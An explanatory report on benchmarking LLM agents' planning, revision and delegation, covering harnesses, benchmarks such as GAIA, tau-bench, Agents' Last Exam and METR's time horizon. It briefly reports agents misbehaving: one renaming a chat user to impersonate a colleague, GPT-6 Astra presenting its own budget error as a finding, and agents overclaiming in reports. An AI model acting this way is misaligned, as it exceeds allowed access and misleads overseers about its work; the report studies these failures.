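# Evaluating long-horizon planning, revision and delegation in LLM agents

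## What do planning, revision and delegation mean for an AI agent, and what is an agent benchmark?

An LLM agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) that works on a task in repeated steps. It acts through software tools and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. People now give these agents jobs that run for hours or longer, such as repairing software, preparing accounts and compiling research. Jobs this long usually require the agent to plan, change the plan when circumstances change, and hand parts of the work to someone else. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, which developers and researchers use to compare agents. Most benchmarks report whether the agent finished the job. Whether they also show how well it planned, revised and delegated depends on what those words mean and how the benchmark works.

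### The agent loop and the harness

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that the harness runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then produces either a final message, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

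The agent's loop ends when the model writes a closing message such as "I added the file", whether or not the file exists. Developers often add an external stopping rule, such as a maximum number of steps.

Nearly every agent works this way. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found variations of the same loop in all of them. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance and the model only carries them out. The distinction matters for testing because the programmer does much of the planning in a workflow.

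On long jobs, the loop can fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, because every tool result makes the prompt longer. Recall also gets worse as the window fills, an effect that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls context rot. Harnesses can replace the history with a summary (compaction), let the agent keep notes in files outside the window, or let it start sub-agents, which work on one part in a fresh window and return a digest of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (word fragments). All of these can lose information. For example, a summary may drop a condition that only turns out to matter fifty steps later.

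Harnesses also differ in what they permit. Some can run several sub-agents at once, while others only support one step after another (*SkVM*, 2026). A model in a harness without sub-agents, and with no person to turn to, cannot delegate, even if it would be good at it. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness, so a benchmark score applies to the two together. The right harness also varies from one model to another. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

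### Three abilities in one office move

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its 40-person office. The current lease ends in ten days, and the budget is $50,000. The agent can send email, place orders, look up suppliers' calendars and edit a shared schedule.

Planning means choosing and ordering actions in advance so that together they meet a goal and its constraints. Some of the sequence is obvious, such as installing cabling before desks and desks before computers. Less obviously, the agent has to book the internet line on day one, although nobody will use it until day eight, because the provider requires a week's notice. The constraints apply to the plan as a whole. Each supplier can look affordable while the total exceeds $50,000, and a cheap moving firm is no use if it is free only on day eleven. Planning also includes gathering information, since nobody told the agent about the week's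 notice and it has to ask before it settles the sequence of jobs. An observer can check the agent's planning from evidence such as the date it booked the line, the sum of its commitments, and the questions it sent before spending any money.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, describes planning in similar terms, as specifying subgoals, the inputs each one needs and the order in which results become available. It also calls for the plan to record which later steps will use each result, information an agent needs when something goes wrong.

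Revision means changing a plan or finished work after new information, including everything that depends on the changed part. On day four, the furniture supplier moves the desk delivery from day six to day eight. The agent first has to notice the change, which is easy if the supplier sends an email. If the supplier only alters the date on its tracking page, this is a silent change, which the agent must discover by checking. The agent then has to decide how to respond. Xu and colleagues distinguish a local defect, which needs a local repair, from a changed prerequisite, which needs a new plan for the remaining steps and a fresh check of the results downstream. Renting folding tables for two days would be a local repair, while moving the computer set-up to day nine and the staff to day ten would be a new plan. If the delivery had slipped by only two hours, the agent should probably have left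 everything alone.

Carrying the change through is the tedious part, and it is easy to leave unfinished. The technicians who were coming on day seven and the movers all need a new date. The agent also has to correct the email it sent days ago, which told 40 people to arrive on day nine. An agent that corrects only the shared schedule has noticed the problem and decided well, but the technicians will still turn up to an empty room.

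The new information can also be about the agent's own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) attributes the difficulty of long runs to errors that the agent has made but cannot see, so later steps build on them. If that is right, an agent that revises well has to notice its own mistakes as well as events like a late delivery, and the mistakes may be harder to notice.

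Delegation means giving a defined part of the work to another agent or a person and using the result. In the office move, the agent gives the network installation to a specialist. If the specialist is also an agent, it is called a sub-agent, and the agent in charge of the whole task is called the main agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that besides dividing up a task, delegation assigns responsibility and authority, and requires the delegator to match the job to the recipient's capabilities and monitor progress.

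Tomašev and colleagues describe a level of complexity below which the overhead of arranging and verifying delegated work can exceed the value of the task. By this standard, writing to the landlord is too simple to delegate, but cabling an office is not. The delegation benchmark *MS-Eval* (2026) measures under-delegation and over-delegation separately because agents can make either error. According to *When to Use Subagents* (2026), sub-agents tend to help when the parts of a task have few links between them, while a single agent often does better on tightly coupled work. The network installation has few links to the rest of the move, since the installer only needs a floor plan and has to deliver working sockets by a certain date. The master schedule is harder to delegate because it is linked to every other job.

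Next, the agent chooses whom to give the subtask to. It might weigh a general electrician who is free tomorrow against a network specialist who is free on day four and costs more. Then it has to write the brief, where agents have a handicap that human managers mostly do not. In *DecisionBench* (2026), another delegation benchmark, the model that receives a subtask sees only the delegating agent's description and its own standing instructions. If the description leaves out the landlord's ban on drilling into one wall, the sub-agent cannot know about it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* lists what a brief needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. An early version of that system sent out briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated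 each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The last step is to check the result. An agent that claims "All sockets live" needs evidence, such as a test reading from each socket. Delegating the work does not remove this need. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,200 runs with six models. In half of the runs, the agents were told to use sub-agents, and in the other half they were told to work alone. Agents read more material when they delegated, but when a review was left incomplete, the final report could still mislead the reader about that.

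Planning, revision and delegation overlap. Deciding to hire the specialist is part of the plan, and if the specialist stops answering email, the plan has to change. Separating the three abilities is still useful because each leaves different evidence.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark built on the office move would need the following parts.

| Part | What it is | In the office move |
|---|---|---|
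| Task | The instruction and the conditions for success | Move 40 people in ten days for at most $50,000 |
| Starting state | Everything that exists when the run begins | Inbox, calendars, price lists, the lease |
| Sandbox | A closed, resettable copy of websites, applications or services | Imitation supplier sites and a mail server |
| Harness | The software around the model | Email and ordering tools, notes, sub-agents |
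| Budget | The limit on the agent's own steps, time or computing cost | 500 steps, say, or $20 of model use |
| Checker | The program, model or person that decides whether a requirement was met | A script that reads the orders and the bank balance |
| Score | The number that sums up the checker's decisions | The share of requirements met |

The sandbox has to be resettable so that every agent starts from the same point, and closed so that no real moving firm receives a booking. It may include a simulated user, a model that plays the client and answers questions from a fixed set of facts. A score applies to a particular level of spending by the agent, which is easy to overlook when reading results. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, compares models at budgets from $1 to $50. Task length is a separate property, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) argues that benchmarks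 measure it in incompatible ways.

The checker needs the most careful design. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run by announcing that it has booked a flight. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Xu and colleagues distinguish four conditions: the agent attempted an action, the interface accepted it, the change took effect, and someone verified that the effect meets the requirement. A poorly designed checker may confirm only the first two. A program can check the database with little effort and in the same way every time. Judging whether the email to the staff was clear takes a person or a model with a rubric, which is a written list of separately scored requirements.

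Checkers also score some answers incorrectly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the expected answer would have.

The same result can score very differently depending on the measure. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement, while a partial score is the share of requirements met. An office move that meets nine of its ten requirements but overruns the lease gets 90% on the partial score and zero on binary completion. Agents also vary from run to run, so testers repeat each task. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time.

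### Why the final score does not identify the failed ability

Suppose the checker finds on day ten that 12 of the 40 desks have no network connection. The agent may have ordered the cabling before it asked for the seating plan, which is a failure of planning. It may have changed the desk layout after the late delivery and never told the specialist, which is a failure to carry a revision through. It may have failed at delegation, either by asking the specialist for only 28 sockets or by asking for 40 and believing a report that all 40 were installed when only 28 were. Or it may have typed the wrong number into an order form, which is not a failure of planning, revision or delegation. The score is the same in every case. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes the same difficulty among developers new to building harnesses for coding agents, who run a standard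 benchmark, see the total move by a few points, and have no idea why.

A success can be just as hard to interpret. If the desks arrive on time, a perfect score is no evidence of how the agent would have handled a late delivery. An agent can also fail before it has a chance to use the ability being measured, as *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) found with agents that carry out security tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing something it had obtained earlier in the run, but intermediate checkpoints showed that in most of the failures it had never obtained it. A fair measure of an ability therefore counts only the runs in which the agent got far enough to use it, and reports how many those were.

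Testers can also intervene in a run. Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, tested phone agents on the same errands in different apps and, in some runs, supplied a list of sub-goals at the start. The lists raised success by 3.2 percentage points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five. They should have helped much more if missing plans were the main cause of failure. The lists probably helped so little because a sub-goal describes what to do but not where to find the button. Tran and colleagues are rightly cautious about this result, since the lists came from a generator that never saw the apps and may have contained errors. An oracle condition, in which testers supply a plan or division of work they know to be right, gives a cleaner comparison.

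Counting how often an agent does something, such as delegating, is a poor way to judge how well it does it. In *APEX-Accounting*, Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of its runs, with an average of 4.9 per task, but its score changed by only −0.8 percentage points under the harness in which it did so. Grok 4.5, the only model with a statistically significant gain, delegated less often, in 69% of its runs. Judging whether a particular delegation was worthwhile requires other evidence.

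## What do general-purpose agent benchmarks measure, and where are they narrow or synthetic?

What a benchmark score shows about planning, revision or delegation depends on what the agent has to produce, which tools it has, and what is checked at the end.

### Early benchmarks: GAIA, WebArena, OSWorld and tau-bench

GAIA, which Mialon and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 466 questions for a general assistant. One of the easier questions is about a clinical trial's enrolment figure, as listed on a government website. The agent may search the web, open attached files and run code, and the checker compares its short answer with a stored one. Harder questions need a chain of lookups in which each result supplies the next search term, so the agent has to work out the sequence itself. This kind of planning is forgiving because the agent changes nothing along the way and can go back after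 a wrong turn.

WebArena (2023) and the first version of OSWorld (2024) test agents in environments they can change. WebArena has about 800 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a few others. In one task, the agent goes through the top ten posts of a books forum and lists those that recommend a single book. In others, it fills in a form or edits a page. OSWorld has about 400 tasks on a desktop computer, such as changing a setting or moving figures from one application to another. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), WebArena's checkers compare the agent's answer, the page address or the page's contents with stored values, while OSWorld's inspect the final state of the machine and its applications. An OSWorld run lasts roughly 30 actions.

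At release, the best agents scored about 15% on GAIA, 14% on WebArena and 12% on OSWorld, compared with 92%, 78% and 72% for people. Clumsy use of the screen explains only part of this gap. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures from five web and desktop benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, and excluded those in which the checker or the task was at fault. Among the remaining 122, planning errors and missed feedback outnumbered wrong clicks. A planning error here meant that the agent ignored part of the instruction, kept retrying a plan that had failed, or relied on a feature the software did not have. But an agent can make all of these errors within 30 actions, and none of them resembles a failure to plan far ahead, such as forgetting to book an internet line a week before it is needed.

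In tau-bench (2024), the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records through a small set of tools, and has to follow a written company policy. The checker compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. The customer reveals requests gradually, so the agent has to ask questions and avoid acting too early. In the shop, for example, it can change the items in an order only once, so it has to collect every change the customer wants before making any. This tests planning under a constraint on a small scale. The benchmark also popularised a strict measure of reliability, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of several attempts. Its conversations are short, however, and the agent seldom has much earlier work to correct.

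### Professional work: GDPval, Toolathlon and TheAgentCompany

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests professional work rather than errands. The agent receives a request with reference files and returns a product such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. According to the summary in *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, GDPval's tasks come from 44 occupations, and experts compare each result with a professional's version without knowing which is which. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts GDPval's tasks at hours to days of work for a person.

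Producing a good deliverable of that size takes planning, and the agent can redo parts of its draft before submitting it. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in about 71% of comparisons. But the agent has the whole request from the start, and the expert judging the work sees only the finished file, so a win doesn't show that the model could have handled a client who changed the brief on the second day. The expert's preference also combines accuracy, judgement and presentation in one verdict, which means a loss doesn't necessarily show that the model planned badly.

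Toolathlon (2025) mainly tests how well agents move between applications. Its 108 tasks draw on 32 applications and about 600 tools, from email and calendars to online shops and databases. In one task, the agent grades programs that students have emailed and enters the marks in a course-management system. Instructions are often brief, so the agent has to look in the accounts to find out what the user means. A script for each task then checks what the accounts contain. To score well, an agent has to put its steps in a workable order and carry details correctly from one application to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 38.6% when the benchmark was released in October 2025, before any of the current leading models came out.

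TheAgentCompany (2024) comes closest of these benchmarks to testing delegation. Its 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company with a chat server, a file store, a code repository and a project tracker, and language models play the agent's colleagues. The agent might have to schedule a meeting between two colleagues, or ask one of them for information that no document contains. In one run, an agent could not find the person it needed on the chat server, so it renamed another user to that person's name. Delegating includes knowing whom to ask and what to do when nobody suitable answers. But the colleagues mostly supply facts and the agent does the work itself, so it does not have to write a brief for a substantial job and then judge the result.

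The scoring in TheAgentCompany is also more informative than a single check at the end. Each task has several checkpoints with different numbers of points, and the partial score is

partial score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × (1 if the agent earned every point, otherwise 0).

An agent that earns three of four points therefore scores 37.5% instead of 75%. The formula keeps agents from earning a high average on easy opening steps, and the checkpoints show roughly where a run went wrong.

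### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam covers more subjects than any of these. Sun and colleagues built it from projects that practitioners had already completed in 55 fields of digital work, many of which took days or weeks. In June 2026 it had 1,490 task instances, of which 323 still awaited final quality control. Only 150 were public. Sun and colleagues keep the rest private so that developers cannot tune their models to them, and plan to rotate some into the public set over time.

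A task runs on a virtual machine with four folders, which hold the input files, the professional software, the agent's output and, hidden from the agent, an expert's reference solution. The agent may write only to the output folder. In one of the public tasks, it turns an electronic schematic into a circuit-board layout by placing the components, adding mounting holes and filling copper areas. The agent can use a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, and each run may last up to five hours. Most tasks use what Sun and colleagues call gate-and-score, in which a program measures the quality of a result only if it first passes a yes-or-no condition. For instructions to a cutting machine, the condition might be that the tool never collides with anything. A collision would then bring the score to zero, however accurate the finished surface. Sun and colleagues use a model as judge only for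 a minority of tasks, mainly those with visual results, and restrict it to narrow yes-or-no questions.

In the June results, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness scored highest, passing 24.0% of all tasks and none of the 38 hardest. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. Snorkel AI helps fund the benchmark. Its leaderboard did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

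Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks, and its scores can't be compared with older ones. The earlier figures in this table come from Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter by the group that co-leads the benchmark, and from Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*.

| Model and harness | Earlier version: passed / partial score | Version 1.1: passed / partial score |
|---|---|---|
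| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 30.6% / 53.6% (152 tasks) | 30.3% / 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 34.2% / 59.3% (147 tasks) | 42.6% / 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 38.2% / 63.2% (147 tasks) | 43.4% / 71.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, ALE-Claw | not listed | 45.9% / 77.4% |

GPT-6 Astra gained eight points between versions and GPT-5.6 Sol gained none, so the rise should not be read as either progress or a uniformly easier exam. The two measures also differ widely. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit but completed fewer than half of the tasks, which suggests that many of its failed attempts included a good deal of usable work.

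Those failures may not be failures of planning. Sun and colleagues sorted the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and attributed about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge of the field. An excellent planner without that knowledge would also fail many of these tasks. Agents often improvised a script when they needed specialist software. A graphical program was the main tool in 34% of the public tasks, but most agents made little use of the screen.

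A high score doesn't seem to require delegation either. Sun and colleagues wrote ALE-Claw, a pared-down harness built around a single action loop, to find out how complex a harness the benchmark needs. With GPT-5.5 it passed 23.0% of the tasks, against 24.0% for Codex, and Gemini 4 Carbon later took first place in the same harness. ALE-Claw also has no long-term memory, but an agent gains nothing from remembering earlier tasks if each one starts on a clean machine.

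### What the tasks leave out

Suppose a benchmark designer turned the office move into a task of this kind. The agent would receive a folder containing the lease, the suppliers' prices and available dates, and a note that the internet provider needs a week's notice. It would have to produce a schedule. The desk delivery would stay on day six, the agent would hire nobody, and a script would check the schedule against the constraints. This would reasonably test whether the agent can put jobs in order, but it would leave out most of what made the office move difficult.

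When the designer states the goal and all the relevant facts in advance, the agent has less planning to do. A real client would say "get us moved by the end of the month" and expect the agent to find out the provider's notice period. Toolathlon's brief instructions and tau-bench's customers leave some of this work to the agent. Quality control in GDPval and Agents' Last Exam has the opposite effect. Experts who review a proposed task for Agents' Last Exam check that the agent has enough context to complete it. That is fair to the agent, but it means that someone else has already worked out much of what the job involves.

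Static environments limit tests of revision more than tests of planning or delegation. In most of these benchmarks, files, records and websites change only when the agent changes them, so it can correct its own mistakes but never finds that a supplier has moved a date. GAIA's agents search the live web, which does change, but nobody designed those changes as a test, and they usually make a stored answer out of date. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) was created to address this limitation, using scripted, unannounced changes over simulated weeks.

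Testers also reset everything after each task, so an agent that leaves behind a confusing spreadsheet never has to work from it a week later. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) therefore makes each agent build on its own earlier files. In the office move, an error in the seating plan would reappear in the cabling order, the desk layout and the email to staff. If a benchmark tested these as four separate tasks with a reset between them, the error would affect only the seating plan, and the agent could still score well on the other three.

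Most of the environments have no colleagues who could take over a task. The harness may allow sub-agents, but these are usually copies of the same model with the same tools, so the agent has little reason to consider who is best at what or whether a cheaper helper would do. Good delegation raises the score only if it improves the final result.

A checker that looks only at the end state gives a correct schedule the same score whether the agent asked about the notice period or booked everything on day one by default. TheAgentCompany's checkpoints reduce this problem, and some tasks in Agents' Last Exam also have milestones.

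Two recent papers have tried to document such gaps by grading other benchmarks in a table. Liu and colleagues rated 13, including GDPval, TheAgentCompany and OSWorld 2.0, the longer successor to OSWorld. None received full marks for having later tasks use what the same agent made earlier, and seven received no credit. Only TheAgentCompany and OSWorld 2.0 received full marks for introducing new inputs or feedback during the work. GDPval received no credit in either category.

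*VibeLifeBench* has a similar table of 13 other benchmarks, rated on whether the agent must act unprompted, whether the world changes independently of the agent, and whether the task is long. None of the eight benchmarks described above is in it. The accompanying text broadly criticizes existing environments for changing only when the agent acts, but the table gives about half of the 13 at least partial credit for a world that changes independently. The table better supports the claim that few benchmarks combine all three features.

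Both tables call for some caution, because each research team chose the columns and gave its own benchmark full marks in all of them. The teams also disagree about what the columns mean. Liu and colleagues count JobBench, a benchmark of occupational tasks, as long-horizon, but *VibeLifeBench* does not. Both could be right, because a task can take a person many hours without having the dependent stages that *VibeLifeBench* requires. Similarly, TheAgentCompany probably gets full marks for new inputs because its colleagues reply to messages, which is much less demanding than a delivery date that changes while the agent is busy elsewhere. The tables are a useful guide to what a benchmark contains if the reader looks up what each tick means.

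### Narrow is not the same as synthetic

Being narrow and being synthetic are separate faults with different remedies, though critics often mention them together. A benchmark is narrow if it covers few subjects or skills, and synthetic if its designers invented the data, had a model write the requests, or replaced real services with imitations. GDPval covers a fairly broad range of subjects and uses realistic professional material, while tau-bench is narrow and almost entirely synthetic.

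| Benchmark | Range of subjects | Taken from real life | Invented for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | General knowledge | The open web | The questions |
| WebArena | Everyday websites | Website software, much of the content | User accounts, requests |
| OSWorld 1.0 | Common desktop software | The applications | Requests, most of the situations |
| tau-bench | A shop and an airline | Little | Customers, records, policies |
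| GDPval | 44 occupations | Work products from professionals | The single, self-contained request |
| Toolathlon | Office, teaching, shopping, data work | Software, some live services | Much of what the accounts contain |
| TheAgentCompany | One software company | Office and coding software | The company and its staff |
| Agents' Last Exam | 55 fields of digital work | Past projects, professional software | The clean machine, the fixed brief |

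Sun and colleagues sorted the contents of earlier benchmarks into their own 55 fields, with a language model's help, and found that WebArena touched four of them, OSWorld five and GDPval 16. Sixteen major benchmarks together left 13 fields empty. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 because Sun and colleagues drew up the list and then collected tasks to fill it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think this kind of breadth is a mistake. They argue that a benchmark of leading models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most, such as chip design and biology, instead of following shares of GDP or a list of occupations. They have an interest in the argument because they publish a competing benchmark based on that principle, but the right mix of subjects does depend on what the user of the score wants to know.

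For evaluating planning, revision and delegation, the range of skills a benchmark tests matters more than the range of subjects it covers. Agents' Last Exam could add a hundred more fields without testing any of the three abilities better, because each task would still have one agent, one brief and one delivery. A benchmark confined to planning office moves could test all three if suppliers changed their dates and the agent could hire specialists, but its results might not carry over to drug safety or law.

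Whether an invented element does harm depends on what the benchmark is for and whether a competent person would act differently if the element were real. The name of the furniture supplier in the office move makes no difference, and neither does an imitation mail server that works like an ordinary one. But if every supplier in the test replies within a second, an agent never has to send a reminder or book something provisionally while it waits. That simplification might be acceptable in a test of scheduling, but it would remove an important part of a test of delegation.

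Invented data can also be too tidy. A real price list may have two versions, one of them out of date, and an agent that has seen only consistent records has had no practice identifying the current one. Benchmark designers can add such flaws deliberately. According to *ShellBench*, the benchmark AutomationBench has 600 business workflows in 47 simulated applications, with misleading records and company rules planted among the data. Although simulated, it may in this respect be closer to office work than a set of real files that has been carefully cleaned.

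Requests written by a model or a careful designer tend to contain everything the agent needs, because the designer has to make sure the task can be solved. People asking for help leave things out, often because they have not thought of them yet. *ShellBench* partly avoids this mismatch by basing its tasks on real user requests.

To compare how two agents react to the same event, the tester has to control the event. This usually requires a simulated service, since a tester can't make a real airline delay a flight at the same moment in every run. A well-made synthetic environment can therefore be better for testing revision than a fully real one.

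Benchmarks built from real work do not necessarily measure planning, revision or delegation either. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached that standard in 15.8% of projects in mid-2026, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark first appeared. The score is good evidence of how well agents do these jobs, but the headline measure is still a judgement of one deliverable per project.

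### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has tried to make its tests more like real employment by giving models the jobs its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which tasks included designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the round covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

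Hong and colleagues warn that this result does not mean the models are two thirds of the way to automation. Models may earn their points on the easier rubric items, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. The models tended to do better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding, and worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or use their judgement. This fits the suspicion that benchmarks with complete instructions overstate agents' abilities, though 11 tasks are too few to establish it.

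In the October round, GPT-6 Astra failed to revise a flawed pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Although it had evidence of this mistake, it reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do instead of raising the limit and repeating the runs. A checker that looked only for a completed experiment and a written conclusion would have missed the error.

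In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. On Epoch's own work, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and neither model met the standard for an employee on any task.

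The October results show the opposite mismatch. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra then ranked above Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two had the same average on Epoch's tasks. An employer choosing between models would have learned little from the index that month, or the next, when it failed to separate two models that performed differently on the tasks.

It is less clear how much can be concluded from the 17 points. With so few tasks, two or three bad results can change an average a lot. The scores also depend on what Epoch's graders consider a good chart or a promising research plan, and another organisation might have ranked the models differently. The set of tasks changes too. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test focused on work that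 people still have to do, but it also holds the average down as models improve.

Epoch's tasks are narrow in subject because they come from a single research organisation, but they are hardly synthetic. Unlike many benchmarks, they require agents to search for context and meet unstated standards. They do not isolate planning, revision or delegation, so the 17-point gap could come from better research plans, closer checking of results, or better judgement of charts.

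## How is the length of a task measured, and does skill on short tasks carry over to long ones?

Designers who want a more demanding test of planning usually start by making the tasks longer. But "longer" has several meanings, and a task can be long in one sense and short in another. It is also unclear how well an agent's results on short tasks predict its results on long ones.

### Hours, steps, tokens, days and dependencies

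Human working time is how long a skilled person would need for the task. Agent steps are rounds of the agent's loop, usually one tool call each. Tokens measure how much text the model reads and writes during the run. Simulated days measure the time that passes in the test world. The depth of dependence is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

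Researchers may call a task "long-horizon" because of its number of steps, tool calls or tokens, or its running time. In *DecisionBench*, the term means many steps within a task, and explicitly not many hours of work. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) gives three measures for a set of 32 scenarios, which take an average of 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of running time. OSWorld 2.0 has desktop tasks that take on the order of an hour, according to *Beyond Task Success* (2026).

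The table below shows how the measures come apart. Its figures are rough estimates for illustration.

| Job | Human working time | Time that passes | Longest chain of dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the 40-person office | 30 hours | Ten days | Six: seating plan, cabling order, installation, desks, computers, staff |
| Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems | 1,000 hours | One hour, with enough helpers | No links between problems |
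| Watching a supplier's page for a new delivery date | A few minutes | A week | Two: notice the date, report it |
| Debugging a complex system | Eight hours | Eight hours | Dozens, because each fix exposes the next fault |

The maths problems and the debugging come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR counts the maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since anyone could split them among many workers. The page-watching job resembles the tasks in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Kunzler Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, who distinguish such monitoring from hours of work in a single sitting. An agent can fail at monitoring by giving up too soon or failing to check the page, but the task requires almost no planning.

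Simulated days are the easiest measure to inflate. An agent may be able to skip an uneventful week in one action, so months in a simulated business such as MerchantBench are not comparable with months of work. In *VibeLifeBench*, the number of simulated days is only weakly related to the score.

### METR's time horizon

The time a task takes a human has become the most widely used measure of its length because of METR's time horizon, the task length at which an agent has a given chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon with a set of 170 tasks.

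METR measures the length of a task by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. One very slow attempt distorts this less than it would distort an ordinary mean. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

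METR then runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by cheating. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In its simplest form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

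where t is the task's length in human time, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls. The 50% horizon is h. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%.

The forum post *tdko's Shortform* gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed on 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. For an employer who needs four successes in five, the relevant figure is 25 minutes, less than a fifth of the 50% figure.

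The horizon measures task difficulty, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR's human testers also start each task without background knowledge. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so a two-hour task on its scale may take much less time for someone who already knows the project.

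The time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

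### Where METR's tasks run out

A reliable horizon estimate needs enough tasks of about that length, and by early 2026 METR had too few long ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set that January, and the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. But the best models' horizons soon reached the upper end of this set's task lengths too. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but advises against taking the number literally because the set has few very long tasks and their human completion times are more often guesses.

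The estimate for Opus 4.6 was originally about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR lowered it after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. A larger change is expected when an agent solves most of the tasks in the set, because the 50% point then lies near or beyond the longest tasks and depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

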